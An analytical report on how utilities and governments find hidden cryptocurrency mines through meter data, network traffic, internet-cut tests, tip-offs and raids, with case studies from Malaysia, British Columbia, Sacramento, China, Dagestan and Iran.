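Malaysia allows mining, but many miners there steal electricity. The national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), looks for spikes in demand and signs of tampering, and has tried out meters on transformers, according to The Star's *Power theft from crypto mining cost TNB RM5.14bil since 2020* (2025). It also keeps a database of the owners and tenants of suspect premises, which it uses to plan inspections, according to The Star's *Billions lost to Bitcoin farms* (2025). Inspectors use drones and handheld thermal devices to look for buildings that give off too much heat.

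Meter readings have led police to some hidden miners. In February 2022, police seized 135 rigs from two shophouses in Banting after TNB reported suspicious readings, according to The Star's *Kuala Langat cops seize 135 crypto-mining rigs over electricity theft suspicions* (2022).

By 2025 TNB had installed 5.56 million smart meters. In February 2026 Fadillah Yusof, the deputy prime minister and energy minister, told parliament that TNB had detected 5,133 thefts involving smart-meter customers since 2021. The losses came to 41 million ringgit (about $10 million), according to the news agency Bernama. The yearly total rose from 379 in 2021 to 1,900 in 2025, according to Borneo Post's *DTM, smart meters help uncover more electricity theft* (2026). TNB was installing more meters over that period, so the rise does not show that theft increased fivefold. The count also includes theft by people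 who were not mining.

Those cases were small compared with the losses from mining. Fadillah had told parliament in November 2025 that illegal miners had cost TNB 5.14 billion ringgit (about $1.2 billion) since 2020. The thefts found through smart meters came to less than 1% of that. They averaged about 8,000 ringgit each, while the mining losses averaged about 355,000 ringgit for each of the 14,489 premises in the minister's answer. TNB may now be catching thieves earlier, before the losses mount up, or smart meters may be better at revealing small thefts than large ones. The totals are consistent with both explanations.

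It is also unclear how many of the 14,489 premises were mines. Malaysiakini's *TNB suffers RM5.1b in losses from power theft, says Fadillah* reported that officials "inspected" that many premises in 91 special operations and opened 77 investigation papers, the files that can lead to a prosecution. Parshall says TNB "uncovered" the same premises. If some inspections found nothing, there were fewer than 14,489 hidden mines, and the average loss per mine was higher.

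Malaysian authorities carried out 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, seizing 75,578 machines and arresting 629 people, the deputy home minister told parliament (reported in *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real*, 2026). That is about 25 machines a raid, which would draw roughly 80 kW if they were current models. But police made only about one arrest for every five raids. Miners often rent the premises and leave them empty or with only a caretaker, so electricity data can lead police to the machines without identifying their owner.

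The account holder may not have known about the mine. Fadillah said some landlords whose tenants had been mining owed up to hundreds of thousands of ringgit in arrears, and he urged owners to put the electricity account in the tenant's name, according to The Star's *More than 5,000 electricity theft cases detected through Smart Meters* (2026).

Kuwait's 2025 crackdown in Al-Wafrah, in the south of the country, arose from a similar incentive. The government subsidises electricity so heavily that mining is profitable even for people who pay their bills. The authorities began seizing machines when hidden farms started to distort the load in residential neighbourhoods. Miners who pay such a low price have less reason to bypass the meter. When their power use is metered, it appears on their bills, so the utility needs a volume test rather than an energy balance to find it.

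### The best-measured campaign: British Columbia

None of these countries has published a good estimate of how much hidden mining there was before and after the search. British Columbia has such an estimate for cannabis growers, whose sites resemble small mining farms. Police files suggest that a typical grower who stole power ran about 36 lamps and used an average of 20–32 kW over the year, which is what six to ten mining rigs would draw.

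BC Hydro, the provincial power company, estimated that growers were stealing 500 GWh (million kWh) a year in 2006 and 850 GWh by about 2011, at a cost of about C$105 million a year. The larger figure is an average load of 97 MW, which is what 29,000 mining rigs would draw. But this was only about 1.6% of BC Hydro's sales and about a seventh of the electricity it already counted as line losses and its own use, so comparing supply with sales across the whole province would not have exposed the theft.

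Parshall divides the 850 GWh by the lighting load of a typical site and gets 3,000–4,800 sites. Including fans and cooling in each site's consumption would reduce the count to about 1,200–1,700. BC Hydro recorded only 430–594 thefts a year between 2006 and 2010, when it relied on a slow manual process. If Parshall's estimate is right, it was catching perhaps a tenth of the sites each year.

The company then installed smart meters and built a system to compare their readings with measurements further up the network. It had planned 30,000 dedicated meters on transformers and feeders but instead used 9,116 measuring points, nearly half of them switches, relays and similar devices that it could already read remotely. There were about six points per feeder, or one for every 200 or so customers. When the readings did not match, the company sent field investigators to find the theft before calling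 the police.

BC Hydro said that its smart-meter programme reduced theft by more than 80%, and that the savings from detecting theft paid for that part of the programme within a year. An opposition politician disputed the company's figures at the time. The energy balance cannot explain most of the fall, because theft had been declining since 2012 and BC Hydro began connecting the network devices to its theft-detection system only in October 2014. Most of the early leads came from analysing data from customers' meters and transformers.

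The 80% figure also measures stolen electricity, not the number of growers. BC Hydro said more than 60% of cannabis growers had been stealing, so up to 40% had been paying. A grower who switched from stealing to paying would have counted as a success, which would satisfy a power company but not a government enforcing a mining ban. By BC Hydro's own figures, an 80% cut would still leave about 170 GWh of theft a year, enough to run nearly 6,000 rigs continuously.

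### How many inspections find something

Inspectors have to visit each suspect address, so the cost of a search depends on how often they find something. Endesa made about 428,000 inspections in 2024 and found 71,000 cases of fraud, or about one case for every six inspections, according to Endesa (2025). These were frauds of all kinds, though cannabis plantations accounted for nearly 30% of the stolen energy.

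The company credits AI with doubling its success rate, and in 2021 it said that one in two inspections chosen with AI found fraud. That is compatible with the lower overall rate in 2024 if AI chose only some of that year's inspections. Inspections prompted by anonymous public reports succeeded slightly more often than the overall rate in 2024, in over 3,500 of about 17,500 cases (20%). In 2025, such reports led to 22,000 inspections and to action at nearly 6,000 supply points, a rate of about 27%.

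Inspection success rates elsewhere vary widely. Greece's network operator checked 1,155 large consumers in tourist areas and found at least 200 thefts (17%). CenterPoint, a Texas utility that investigates about 3,000 possible thefts a month, reported that 50–60% of its field visits confirmed one. Digital Money Box's *Malaysia Seizes 1,720 Bitcoin Mining Machines in Electricity Theft Crackdown* reported that police in an operation aimed at miners inspected 75 premises in one district and found illegal mining at 30 of them (40%). A high rate does not show that a utility has found most thieves, because it can raise its rate by visiting only the most suspicious addresses and will then miss more of them.

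Better software reduces wasted visits, but many will remain because hidden miners are rare. *Electricity Theft Detection from Electricity, Gas and Water Measurements using Machine Learning* (2026) reports accuracy above 95% in experiments, with near-perfect results for businesses and weaker ones for homes. Suppose a utility has a million customers, of whom 1,000 are stealing, and its software classifies 95% of both thieves and honest customers correctly. It would flag 950 thieves and about 50,000 honest customers, so fewer than one in 50 flagged customers would be a thief.

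Many ordinary households use as much power as a small mine. Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025) reports that SMUD's analysts admitted air conditioning, heat pumps or a large house could put a home on the Sacramento lists. Ban the Cams' *Judge rules police can't use electricity data to hunt pot grows* (2025) reports that police also targeted a man whose high use came from medical equipment. When SMUD lowered its threshold from 7,000 to 2,800 kWh, it could find smaller growers, but it also put many more such homes at risk of a police visit.

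A utility can use hourly data to clear some customers wrongly suspected of mining. Air conditioning use changes with the weather, while a mining rig draws nearly the same power in April as in August. Medical equipment that runs all day is harder to distinguish from a rig. The utility could also ask the customer for an explanation before involving the police. But checking hourly data means examining customers' daily lives more closely.

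### Privacy and the Sacramento lawsuit

Hourly electricity readings can show when people sleep, shower and are away from home. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, made this argument against the Sacramento programme on behalf of two residents and a community organisation. Several times a year, police asked SMUD to search the records of all its 650,000 customers, and SMUD gave them more than 33,000 tips over the life of the programme. The plaintiffs also argued that the searches fell unfairly on Asian residents. Their evidence included text messages in which utility officials remarked on the Asian ethnicity of some households with high usage.

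In November 2025 the Sacramento County Superior Court ruled that the programme broke a state law on the confidentiality of electricity data. SMUD had relied on an exception for ongoing investigations. The judge found that the police requests were not an investigation, because they covered whole postal districts at regular intervals, on a form that SMUD had designed, without any report of a particular crime. EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026) reports that the court also rejected SMUD's arguments that it owned the data, had a free-speech right to search them and had its customers' consent.

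The Sacramento County Superior Court then ordered SMUD to stop giving police customer information by ZIP code unless there was an ongoing investigation (*Preemptory Writ of Mandate*, 2026). In March the residents' lawyers asked the court to award them about $2.1 million in fees and costs.

The ruling concerns what a utility may give to the police. The order does not mention a utility's own searches of meter data for unpaid electricity, and police who already suspect a particular address can still ask about it. The court dismissed the claim that the programme violated the search-and-seizure clause of California's constitution, so its decision rests on a statute, which the state legislature could change.

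Supporters of screening can also partly answer the privacy objection by collecting less revealing data. Measurements at a transformer or feeder cover many customers and reveal little about any one of them, although a full energy balance still needs customers' monthly totals. Parshall points out that American law protects businesses less than homes against official searches, and that inspectors can obtain administrative warrants for commercial premises. Screening only business meters would raise fewer objections but miss miners in flats.

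A utility looking for theft can also defend its search as protecting its own revenue. That defence covers nearly all the known finds because, as Parshall observes, almost every case involved either stolen power or a household account used for commercial work. The utility has no such reason to look for a miner who pays the commercial price on a commercial meter, and who is also a good customer. To find that miner, a government would have to order the utility to search, as China did. Under a law like California's, it might also need new legislation before the utility could hand over the names.

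## Finding hidden miners by network traffic, tip-offs and inspection

Electricity data will not reveal a miner who pays full price or draws power through a larger customer's meter. But nearly every miner needs an internet connection, and mining rigs make noise and heat that neighbours notice.

### What a connection to a pool reveals

A mining rig in a pool keeps a connection open to the pool's server all day. Pools advertise their servers to let miners join, so an internet provider can list those servers and record which customers connect to them. Once those records identify a building, investigators can also access the electricity account, as Fortune reported.

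Mining produces too little traffic to attract attention, so only the traffic's destination shows that a customer is mining. Forkast's *China’s Jiangsu province works to wipe out covert crypto mining* reported that Jiangsu's communications regulator measured about 137 megabits per second flowing to mining pools from 4,502 IP addresses in 2021. That is about 30 kilobits per second for each address, around a hundredth of what a high-definition video stream needs.

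Miners can hide which pool they use by connecting their rigs through a proxy, an intermediate computer, often abroad, that passes their messages on to the pool. The local provider then sees a connection to an unfamiliar server, and the pool sees the proxy's address instead of the miner's. A proxy costs a miner almost nothing because rigs send so little data. An investigator can still look for connections that stay open for weeks and carry small, regular messages, but burglar alarms and other household devices make similar ones.

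Blocking mining pools can make monitoring harder. In late November 2021, Chinese users lost access to some of the largest pools because someone had redirected the pools' domain names to the wrong addresses, according to CoinDesk's *China’s Qihoo 360 Built Crypto Mining Monitoring Software to Support Crackdown* (2021). This stops careless miners, but determined ones switch to proxies, which hide them from officials watching for direct connections to the pools.

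### The Chinese address counts

The Jiangsu addresses used 260,000 kWh a day, only 0.01% of the province's electricity demand, according to Fortune. Closing them all would have done almost nothing to ease Jiangsu's power shortage at the time.

The survey did find miners whom a meter screen could easily miss. If an average American home added 2.4 kW, the average load of a Jiangsu address, it would use about 2,630 kWh a month, just under the threshold Sacramento's utility was using in 2023.

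If the regulator's figures are right, many of the machines must have been old or ill-suited to Bitcoin. The regulator put their combined hash rate at just over 10,000 TH/s. About 90 good Bitcoin rigs of the time could have supplied that while drawing 300 kW, or 3% of the power it attributed to mining in the province. GPUs mining other currencies could account for much of the remaining power.

Some of the people using these addresses did not know they were mining. According to Parshall, the 21% at public institutions and businesses included firms whose computers had been hijacked. Hijackers install mining software on other people's computers and keep the coins, while the owners pay for the electricity.

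Zhejiang's internet authority identified 4,699 mining addresses in July 2021 and linked 183 of them to 78 state-owned entities, Forkast reported, citing an article by the Communist Party's anti-corruption body. In September, inspection teams raided 20 of the entities and found that 14 were mining on purpose, a success rate of 70%. The rate was 40% in the Malaysian operation that used leads on illegal miners. Over the whole Zhejiang investigation, officials found that 34 entities had mined deliberately and 32 had computers that were infected. They stopped 68 machines and penalised 48 people.

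Network data therefore led inspectors to real mining in most cases, but they had to visit to tell culprits from victims. The raids came about two months after the addresses were identified. The results cover only state bodies, so they give no success rate for the other 4,516 addresses, most of them presumably in homes and private firms.

Qihoo 360, a Chinese internet security company, made the broadest count, detecting an average of 109,000 active mining addresses a day in November 2021. Most were in Guangdong, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Shandong, none of which had been among the four main mining provinces before the ban. Miners mainly used home broadband and company lines, according to NDTV. Qihoo was promoting software that gives officials each miner's address, location, network type and how often it connects, so it had a commercial reason to show that plenty of miners remained.

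If each of those addresses drew as much as the average one in Jiangsu, the total would be about 260 MW, or 79,000 rigs. But addresses don't correspond one-to-one with sites. Statista's *Number of monthly active mining host IPs in China* gives 4.7 million addresses for the end of 2021, 43 times Qihoo's daily figure. Internet providers often change a home customer's address, and a miner who got a new one every day would appear about 30 times in a monthly count. That alone could explain most of the gap. Statista adds that miners spread their machines over several addresses to avoid detection. A farm can also put hundreds of rigs behind a single address, which lowers the count.

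Traffic monitoring is cheap for a government that can already inspect its internet providers' traffic, and it covers every building at once. A government without that access would first have to obtain it and would face privacy objections at least as strong as those to screening electricity meters.

### Cutting the internet to see what stops

A proxy can't hide a miner if the whole area goes offline. A rig that loses its connection gets no new work and normally stops mining within minutes, so its power draw falls sharply. Engineers can therefore estimate an area's mining load by cutting its internet and measuring the drop in electricity supplied to the area. This estimate includes rigs that bypass their meters and rigs at hosted sites.

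Engineers in Dagestan, a republic in southern Russia, looked for hidden miners in the villages of Balakhani and Maidanskoye, where residents had complained of power cuts, according to www1.ru's *Dozens of Illegal Crypto Farms Discovered in Dagestan* (2025). Internet providers helped them cut the connection briefly and without warning, and the electricity load fell by 3.2 MW, which the engineers took to be about 900 mining rigs. Digital Watch's *Russian power firms find new way to spot illegal crypto miners* reported that fewer than 900 families live there, so the villages had at least one rig per family on average.

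Ordinary electronics cannot explain a fall that large. If 900 households had each switched off 100 watts of televisions and computers when the internet went down, the load would have fallen by 0.09 MW, or 3% of the drop. The number of rigs is less certain because it depends on assuming that each drew about 3.6 kW. At 3 kW each, there would have been nearly 1,070.

A drop measured at a substation shows how much mining there is but not which buildings it is in. Meters on neighbourhood transformers could narrow the search to a few streets if engineers read them during the cut. Inspectors then have to go door to door. www1.ru reported that miners in the republic disguise farms as outbuildings or put them underground. Raids in the surrounding district uncovered 35 cases of electricity use without a contract, and the authorities took action against 30 people.

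Mining was still going on in the villages a year after the test became public. In May 2026, inspectors found 20 more rigs in Balakhani drawing 70 kW without a contract, according to www1.ru's *20 Miners and Off-Grid Connection* (2026). Their load was about 2% of what the test had revealed. The owner may have escaped the earlier raids or started mining afterwards.

The test needs little equipment, but everyone in the area loses online payments, messages and possibly emergency calls. It also fails if the miner has a separate connection. Tom's Hardware's *Mexican cartel's crypto farm seized in mountain raid* reported that Mexican police seized about 300 GPUs and eight satellite antennas from a farm in the mountains of Puebla in September 2026. Cutting the local cable and mobile networks would not have stopped a farm that mined over a satellite link.

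An internet shutdown during Iran's June 2025 conflict with Israel was something like an unplanned, national version of this test. Electricity use fell by 2,400 MW, which Tavanir, the state grid company, attributed to more than 900,000 illegal rigs going offline, according to Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran’s power shortage* (2025). That works out at 2.7 kW per rig, which is plausible.

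However, a deputy director of Tavanir, Mohammad Allahdad, put the total draw of mining at nearly 2,000 MW. If that is right, at least 400 MW of the fall had some other cause, even if every rig in the country stopped. The war is an obvious candidate, because people fled Tehran and businesses closed. The shutdown would also have interrupted legal work that depends on the internet. Weather could matter too, because cooler days reduce the use of air conditioning and the whole fall was only about 3% of Iran's peak demand of over 70,000 MW. Tavanir also had an interest in a high figure, since it could then blame blackouts on illegal miners rather than on a shortage of power stations.

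Hourly data could help separate these causes. Rigs would stop within minutes of the shutdown, day and night, and start again when the connection returned. Factory closures and departures from the city would change demand more gradually and mostly during the day. The Dagestan result is more convincing because the engineers chose when to make the cut, and little else could have changed in those few minutes.

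A longer Iranian shutdown began on 28 February 2026, during US and Israeli military operations. Connectivity dropped to about 4% of normal, according to ThaiCERT's *Internet in Iran Nearly Goes Dark Amid U.S. and Israeli Military Operations* (2026). There appears to be no official estimate of the shutdown's effect on mining comparable to the 2025 claim, and the fighting would make one hard to interpret. SBS's *'An old move'* reported that a domestic network kept running while access to the global internet stayed at roughly 1% of pre-war levels. Some rigs could have kept mining by using that network to reach a computer with its own link abroad.

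### Complaints, patrols and informers

Large farms are often found because they overload the local grid. Parshall reports that in January 2024 police and power company staff in Makhachkala, Dagestan's capital, found 620 rigs in the underground car park of an apartment block while following up complaints about voltage surges in the building. The owner was accused of stealing 1.75 million kWh. If each rig drew 3.3 kW, the farm would have used that much in about five weeks. Iran International reported that complaints about voltage drops led officials to 108 rigs in an abandoned factory near Ahvaz, in southern Iran, in July 2025.

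These leads take the enforcer no work until someone has to check them, and they work whether or not the miner pays for power. But whether a farm causes a voltage problem depends on its size and the strength of the local network. Two rigs in a flat will rarely cause one, though the neighbours might hear the fans. Dagestan's authorities have asked residents to report loud equipment, overheated rooms and unusually high electricity use, according to www1.ru. Iranian officials also look for surveillance cameras on buildings that are supposed to be empty, and Tavanir pays rewards for tips to its reporting line.

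Routine patrols find some farms that nobody has reported. In 2025 inspectors checking a power line in Buryatia, in Siberia, came across a truck carrying 95 rigs and its own transformer. A mobile farm like that can leave before anyone analyses a month of meter data. Inspectors can also find a farm before it starts running, when there is no electricity use or network traffic to detect. Caucasian Knot reported that inspectors found 76 machines in a multi-storey building in Dagestan before the owner had connected them to the grid.

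Russian mining farms are usually discovered after an abnormal rise in electricity load or complaints about outages, and finding one takes several weeks to several months, according to a report that Parshall cites. Inspectors also have limited time to follow up tip-offs. One respondent to a 2025 British consultation said that companies investigated only 37% of the leads from the national tip-off service, and that 22% of those investigated led to a confirmed theft. On those figures, about 8% of tip-offs lead to a confirmed theft.

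### Where leads come from and what they cost

Parshall found a count of leads by source only for Britain. Five electricity suppliers gave these figures to Ofgem, the energy regulator, in 2013. They cover all kinds of electricity theft.

| Source of lead | Share |
|---|---|
| Meter readers | 26% |
| Meter operators, who install and maintain meters | 21% |
| Tip-offs, police and others | 24% |
| Specialist theft-investigation services | 14% |
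| Data analysis | 8% |
| Local network operators | 7% |

Nearly half the leads came from people who visited the meter for other work. Data analysis supplied only one in 12, but few British homes had smart meters in 2013, so suppliers had little detailed data to analyse. The figures also count suspicions rather than confirmed thefts, and a meter reader who sees a cut seal may be right more often than an anonymous caller.

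Smart meters can weaken the largest of these sources, because a company that reads meters remotely sends fewer people to look at them. In *Tackling electricity theft* (2013), Ofgem expected tamper alerts and more detailed data to improve detection. British suppliers and network operators were then finding 20,000 to 25,000 thefts a year. In 2022/23, suppliers confirmed 16,581, against a target of 41,000. The 2022/23 figure excludes thefts found by network operators, so detection may not have fallen, but it clearly had not risen sharply.

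Most of the cost lies in following up leads. The companies that answered Ofgem's questionnaire spent about £22 million on investigations in 2010, or roughly £900 to £1,100 for each theft found in a typical year. They detected stolen electricity with a retail value of £19 million. Ofgem's *Electricity theft* (2013) assumed that a national service to generate leads from data would cost £700,000 to set up and run, about 3% of what the companies spent on investigations.

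British suppliers also had a financial reason not to look for theft. All suppliers shared the cost of undetected theft, but a supplier that found a theft had to pay for the stolen electricity even if the thief didn't. Cannabis farms were especially unattractive to pursue because they used about 12,000 kWh a month, cost more to investigate and were unlikely to repay the money. To offset this, Ofgem considered paying suppliers for each confirmed theft, using £400 as an illustrative figure. Governments may likewise have to pay power companies to search for miners.

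## Raids, penalties and relapse: Iran and Kosovo

Inspectors can seize the machines from a hidden mine, but the owner can buy more and start again elsewhere. How often that happens depends largely on the price of electricity. Iran and Kosovo both tried to suppress mining in places where power was free or nearly free. Iran has been seizing rigs since 2019, and in 2025 its grid company, Tavanir, still believed hundreds of thousands were running. Kosovo's campaign was much smaller, and police made their largest reported seizures in a region where households had not paid for electricity since 1999.

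### Iran's licences

Tavanir estimates that Iranian customers pay about a tenth of what their electricity costs to produce, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* (2025). The Times of Israel's *Amid rolling blackouts in Iran, some blame power-intensive cryptocurrency mining* puts the price in August 2024 at 0.2 US cents per kWh. At that price, a month's electricity for a current mining rig costs about $5, compared with $439 at the American household price.

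In June 2019, Iranian officials blamed miners for a 7% jump in the country's electricity use. *Power outages rekindle controversies over Bitcoin mining in Iran* (Sinaiee, 2024) reports that the government then stopped miners from using subsidised industrial power, and that the authorities seized about 1,000 machines from two derelict factories in Yazd province. In July the government legalised mining as an industry for anyone with a licence.

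CoinDesk reported in January 2021 that applicants for a licence had to register with the industry ministry and disclose their identity, the size of their farm and the type of rig. Owners of smuggled rigs also had to pay the customs duty they had avoided, although there had been no legal way to import a rig until shortly before then. The Ukrainian company BeeMiner said getting its licence took two and a half months and required "persistence, connections and resources".

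Licensed miners also paid more for power. The government first charged them the export price for electricity, then cut that by 47% in 2020, according to the Middle East Institute. CoinDesk reports an increase from 482 to 1,930 rials per kWh, or from about 1.1 to 4.6 cents at the official exchange rate. That would add about $90 to a current rig's monthly bill.

Few miners registered. In January 2021 the energy ministry counted 24 licensed farms drawing 310 MW. The average farm drew 13 MW, enough for roughly 4,000 rigs, so the licensing system had mainly attracted large operators. Fortune (2021) reported that by May there were 50 licensed centres, but they used only 209 MW, and 85% of mining was unlicensed. If that percentage refers to electricity, unlicensed miners were drawing about 1,200 MW.

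### Bans that licensed miners obeyed

Power cuts hit Tehran and other cities in January 2021, and officials blamed mining. They shut 1,620 unregistered farms and seized 45,000 rigs, which the Middle East Institute says had been drawing 95 MW. They also took a licensed farm off the grid, a joint Iranian and Chinese operation near Rafsanjan, in the south-east. It had 54,000 machines and a capacity of 175 MW, and was the largest legal mine in the country according to Middle East Eye's *Iran*. Its operator denied causing the blackouts and blamed an inefficient power industry.

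Nominally, closing that one farm saved nearly twice as much power as raiding 1,620 hidden ones. The saving may have been smaller, because CoinDesk cites an electricity bill that puts the farm's load at just under 60 MW. Still, closing the farm took only one order to a known address. The blackouts continued anyway, as the Iranian Bitcoin advocate Ziya Sadr pointed out to CoinDesk. In April the local member of parliament told the chamber that the Chinese money in the Rafsanjan farm "should not be lost", and IranWire reported that mining there was about to resume.

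In late May, as a hot, dry summer drove up electricity demand, President Hassan Rouhani's government banned all mining for nearly four months. Licensed miners restarted in September but had to stop again when winter heating increased demand, according to Digital Money Box's *Iranian Power Utility Tavanir Vows Severe Measures Against Unlicensed Crypto Miners*. In June 2022 the government cut power to all 118 licensed centres, the third halt in a year. Blockworks' *Iran Cracks Down on Crypto Miners as Electricity Demand Surges* noted that illegal miners might be unaffected.

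These halts quickly relieved some of the strain on the grid and took little effort to enforce, because Tavanir could switch off a licensed farm whenever it ran short of power. But they made a licence even less attractive, because a registered miner might lose a third of the year's income while an unregistered neighbour kept mining through the summer.

### Seizures, fines and rewards

In June 2021 Tehran police seized 7,000 rigs at one illegal farm, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Seizes 7,000 Cryptocurrency Computer Miners, Largest Haul to Date* (2021). Later that year Forkast reported Tavanir's count of seized devices as 216,758, from 5,380 farms. The count soon rose to 221,390 devices from 5,756 sites, an average of 38 per site. Digital Money Box's *Iran Continues Crackdown on Illegal Crypto Mining, Seizes Hundreds of Mining Rigs* adds that the prosecutor-general's office had forbidden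 the release of confiscated machines until parliament decided how to treat unregistered miners, which presumably means some owners had been getting their rigs back.

Officials now seem to be finding smaller sites. Iran International reported that in Alborz province, next to Tehran, they closed 26 farms between March and June 2025 and seized 168 rigs, an average of six or seven per farm. *İran polisi* (Odoğlu, 2026) gives national police figures for four months of 2026: 7,556 rigs, 721 court cases and 733 people detained. That is about ten rigs per case, and police described only 11 of the sites as farms.

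The fall in the average from 38 rigs per site to ten suggests but doesn't prove that miners are spreading out, because different agencies may count sites differently. Masih Alavi, who runs a licensed Iranian mining company, told the Associated Press that miners rent several flats and divide their machines among them, which fits the fall. If the averages are comparable, police must now visit three or four addresses to seize as many rigs as they once found at one.

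Iranian police detained about one person per case, while Malaysian police arrested about one person for every five raids. In the same four months, the Iranian police also seized 997 terminals for Starlink, a satellite internet service that could keep a mining rig online when the government cuts the ordinary connection.

For years Iran punished miners without a specific law against what they were doing. Owners of unregistered rigs could lose them and be fined up to three times their value, according to Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown*. But in December 2024, Sinaiee wrote, Iran still had no specific law against mining with subsidised energy, and Tavanir's chief executive was urging judges to act.

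Iran's parliament approved the first article of a bill on the illegal use of utilities on 2 December 2026. According to the Russian news agency Prime's report *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (2026), unauthorised miners would forfeit their equipment and pay two to four times the value of the power or fuel they had used. Repeat offenders could go to prison. Parliament had not yet approved the whole bill.

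Some miners may have paid far more than the official fine. A home miner who used the name Basir told CoinDesk that police came to the house in 2018 looking for an unlicensed gun and at first mistook the rigs for "a spy server". Basir described spending a week in jail, selling a house and a car, and using savings to pay the bail. CoinDesk could not verify the details.

The authorities have also offered increasing rewards for tips. One reward was worth $24, according to Cointelegraph's *Iran is giving $24 to anyone who reports illegal crypto miners*. By December 2024 Tavanir was offering $725, and in July 2025 up to 200 million tomans, or about $2,300. In June 2026 the deputy energy minister, Mostafa Mashhadi, complained that illegal mining was burdening the grid and again publicised the rewards. In remarks reported in The National's *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian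 authorities warn* (2026), he said there were plans to find and close illegal sites but gave no target.

Even the largest reward could save Iran money. Ten rigs use about 24,000 kWh a month. If Iran's production cost is ten times the 0.2-cent price, or 2 cents per kWh, that electricity costs about $480 to produce, and a $2,300 reward pays for itself within five months. This assumes that the miner does not replace the rigs.

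### How many rigs are still running

In March 2025 Tavanir said it had seized 240,000 rigs in three years and that they had been drawing about 800 MW. One of its deputy directors estimated that 700,000 more were still running and using about 2,000 MW. That works out to 3.3 kW per seized rig and 2.9 kW per rig still running, both of which are plausible.

On these figures, Tavanir had seized about a quarter of the 940,000 rigs. At 80,000 seizures a year, it would need almost nine more years to remove the other 700,000 if nobody bought new ones. An owner had roughly a 10% chance of losing a given rig in a year.

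The true chance of seizure may have been much lower. Tavanir had already reported 221,390 seizures, apparently by autumn 2021. If the 240,000 is a running total from the start of the campaign, the company took fewer than 20,000 rigs over the next three years or so, which would put the yearly chance below 1%. At the pace of their 2026 figures, the police would seize about 23,000 rigs a year, or 3% of 700,000, which falls between the two estimates. Tavanir's own inspectors may have taken others.

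The number still running is just as uncertain. CoinGeek reported an estimate from the head of Tehran's electricity distribution company of 427,000 rigs in the country, well below Tavanir's. The main official estimates are these:

| Date | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Over 300 MW of unauthorised mining | Middle East Eye |
| Autumn 2021 | Almost 2,000 MW of unlicensed mining | Digital Money Box |
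| February 2025 | Up to 3,000 MW of illegal mining | bne IntelliNews |
| March 2025 | 700,000 illegal rigs, about 2,000 MW | Iran International |
| 2025 | 427,000 rigs, over 1,400 MW | CoinGeek |
| July 2025 | Nearly 2,000 MW; over 900,000 illegal rigs | Iran International |

Tavanir reported almost the same mining load in 2025 as in 2021, after years of raids. Miners may have replaced what they lost, or the company may have been repeating a figure it had never measured well. The last row combines one official's estimate of the load with the number of rigs Tavanir inferred from the internet shutdown of June 2025.

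Some official statements are wrong. One is that 252,000 seized rigs would have used 4,000 MW, which is 16 kW each, about five times what a rig draws. Officials have often said that mining one bitcoin takes as much electricity as 440 homes use. According to Prime, a member of parliament's legal committee repeated this in December 2026 as a claim that mining equipment uses as much electricity in an hour as 440 homes. The head of Iran's mining oversight initiative had earlier said that a single rig uses as much as 12 households.

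Other evidence also suggests that Tavanir's figure is too high. Sinaiee quotes an Iranian cryptocurrency expert who put the country's share of Bitcoin mining below 0.1% in December 2024. A 0.1% share would have been about 7,000 rigs as fast as a good model from 2021, while 700,000 such rigs would have made up nearly a tenth of the whole network.

The expert argued that the blockchain reveals each country's share. But such estimates come from mining-pool data, and Alavi says Iranian miners now hide their location with virtual private networks. The low figure is hard to reconcile with police seizing more than 7,000 rigs in four months of 2026. The high figure is easier to believe if many of the machines are old and slow, or mine other currencies.

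Even if Tavanir is right about the load, mining explains only part of Iran's shortage. Tavanir's Mohammad Allahdad said in July 2025 that mining took about 5% of the country's electricity and accounted for up to 20% of the deficit. Earlier that year, the head of the power plants' trade association predicted a deficit of 25,000 MW. A mining load of 2,000 MW would be 8% of that.

### Mosques, state bodies and the Revolutionary Guards

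Mosques, schools and hospitals in Iran receive free electricity, so a mining rig in one of them costs nothing to run. According to CoinDesk, the deputy energy minister said in 2019 that some mining farms were in schools and mosques, and the government asked clerics to issue religious rulings against stealing electricity. Tehran's electricity distribution company later seized 9,404 rigs in under a year, many of them reportedly in such places, according to Digital Money Box's *9,404 Crypto Mining Devices Seized by Iranian Authorities Since March*.

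The best-known picture of mosque mining is weaker evidence than the minister's statement, which does not depend on it. In 2019 Mahsa Alimardani, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, shared the photograph, which supposedly showed about 100 rigs in a mosque. The Informer Post reported that Alimardani then acknowledged that people had questioned whether it was genuine.

The Tehran Stock Exchange is the clearest case of mining at an official institution. In September 2021 inspectors found rigs in its basement, and the head of the exchange, Ali Sahraee, first denied that they existed and then said they were for research, according to CoinGeek. Sahraee left the job within days. The exchange's board confirmed that it had installed the machines the year before "for research purposes" and admitted that its financial reporting on them was incomplete, according to Iran International's *Tehran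 Stock Exchange Head Resigns After Crypto Mining Machines Uncovered* (2021).

Fateme Zolqadr, a member of parliament, said in 2019 that two of the state broadcaster's studios had been mining cryptocurrency. Rouhani's chief of staff replied that the government had no mining farms but did not mention the broadcaster, according to Middle East Eye.

The most serious allegation is that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, mines on a large scale and is outside the power company's control. Part of this allegation goes back to January 2021, when the journalist Masoud Nouri wrote of rumours that a "military body" was a partner in the Rafsanjan farm and asked the energy ministry to explain. Iran International's *Cryptocurrency Mining Blamed For Electricity Outages in Iran* reported this as a rumour and said the body was presumably the Guards. By 2025 others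 were stating it as fact.

One of them, Kia (2025), wrote *A Brief History of Mining in Iran* for an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. The article also claims that armed Guards stopped the energy ministry from closing an illegal mine in 2021, and that the state and its affiliates owned about 100,000 of Iran's 180,000 rigs in 2023. Kia names no witness or location for the standoff. The total of 180,000 is about a quarter of Tavanir's later estimate. The group also has a political interest in blaming the Guards for blackouts.

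Other evidence is suggestive. A founder of the Chinese mining pool Lubian, which built a farm in Iran, boasted in 2020 of good relations with two ministries "and even the army". The US Treasury and Israel have acted against Bitcoin wallets they link to the Guards, but the coins in those wallets may not have come from mining. The Iranian journalist Ehsan Norouzi told CoinDesk that the Guards control many institutions with free electricity, and that there was no proof all of them were mining.

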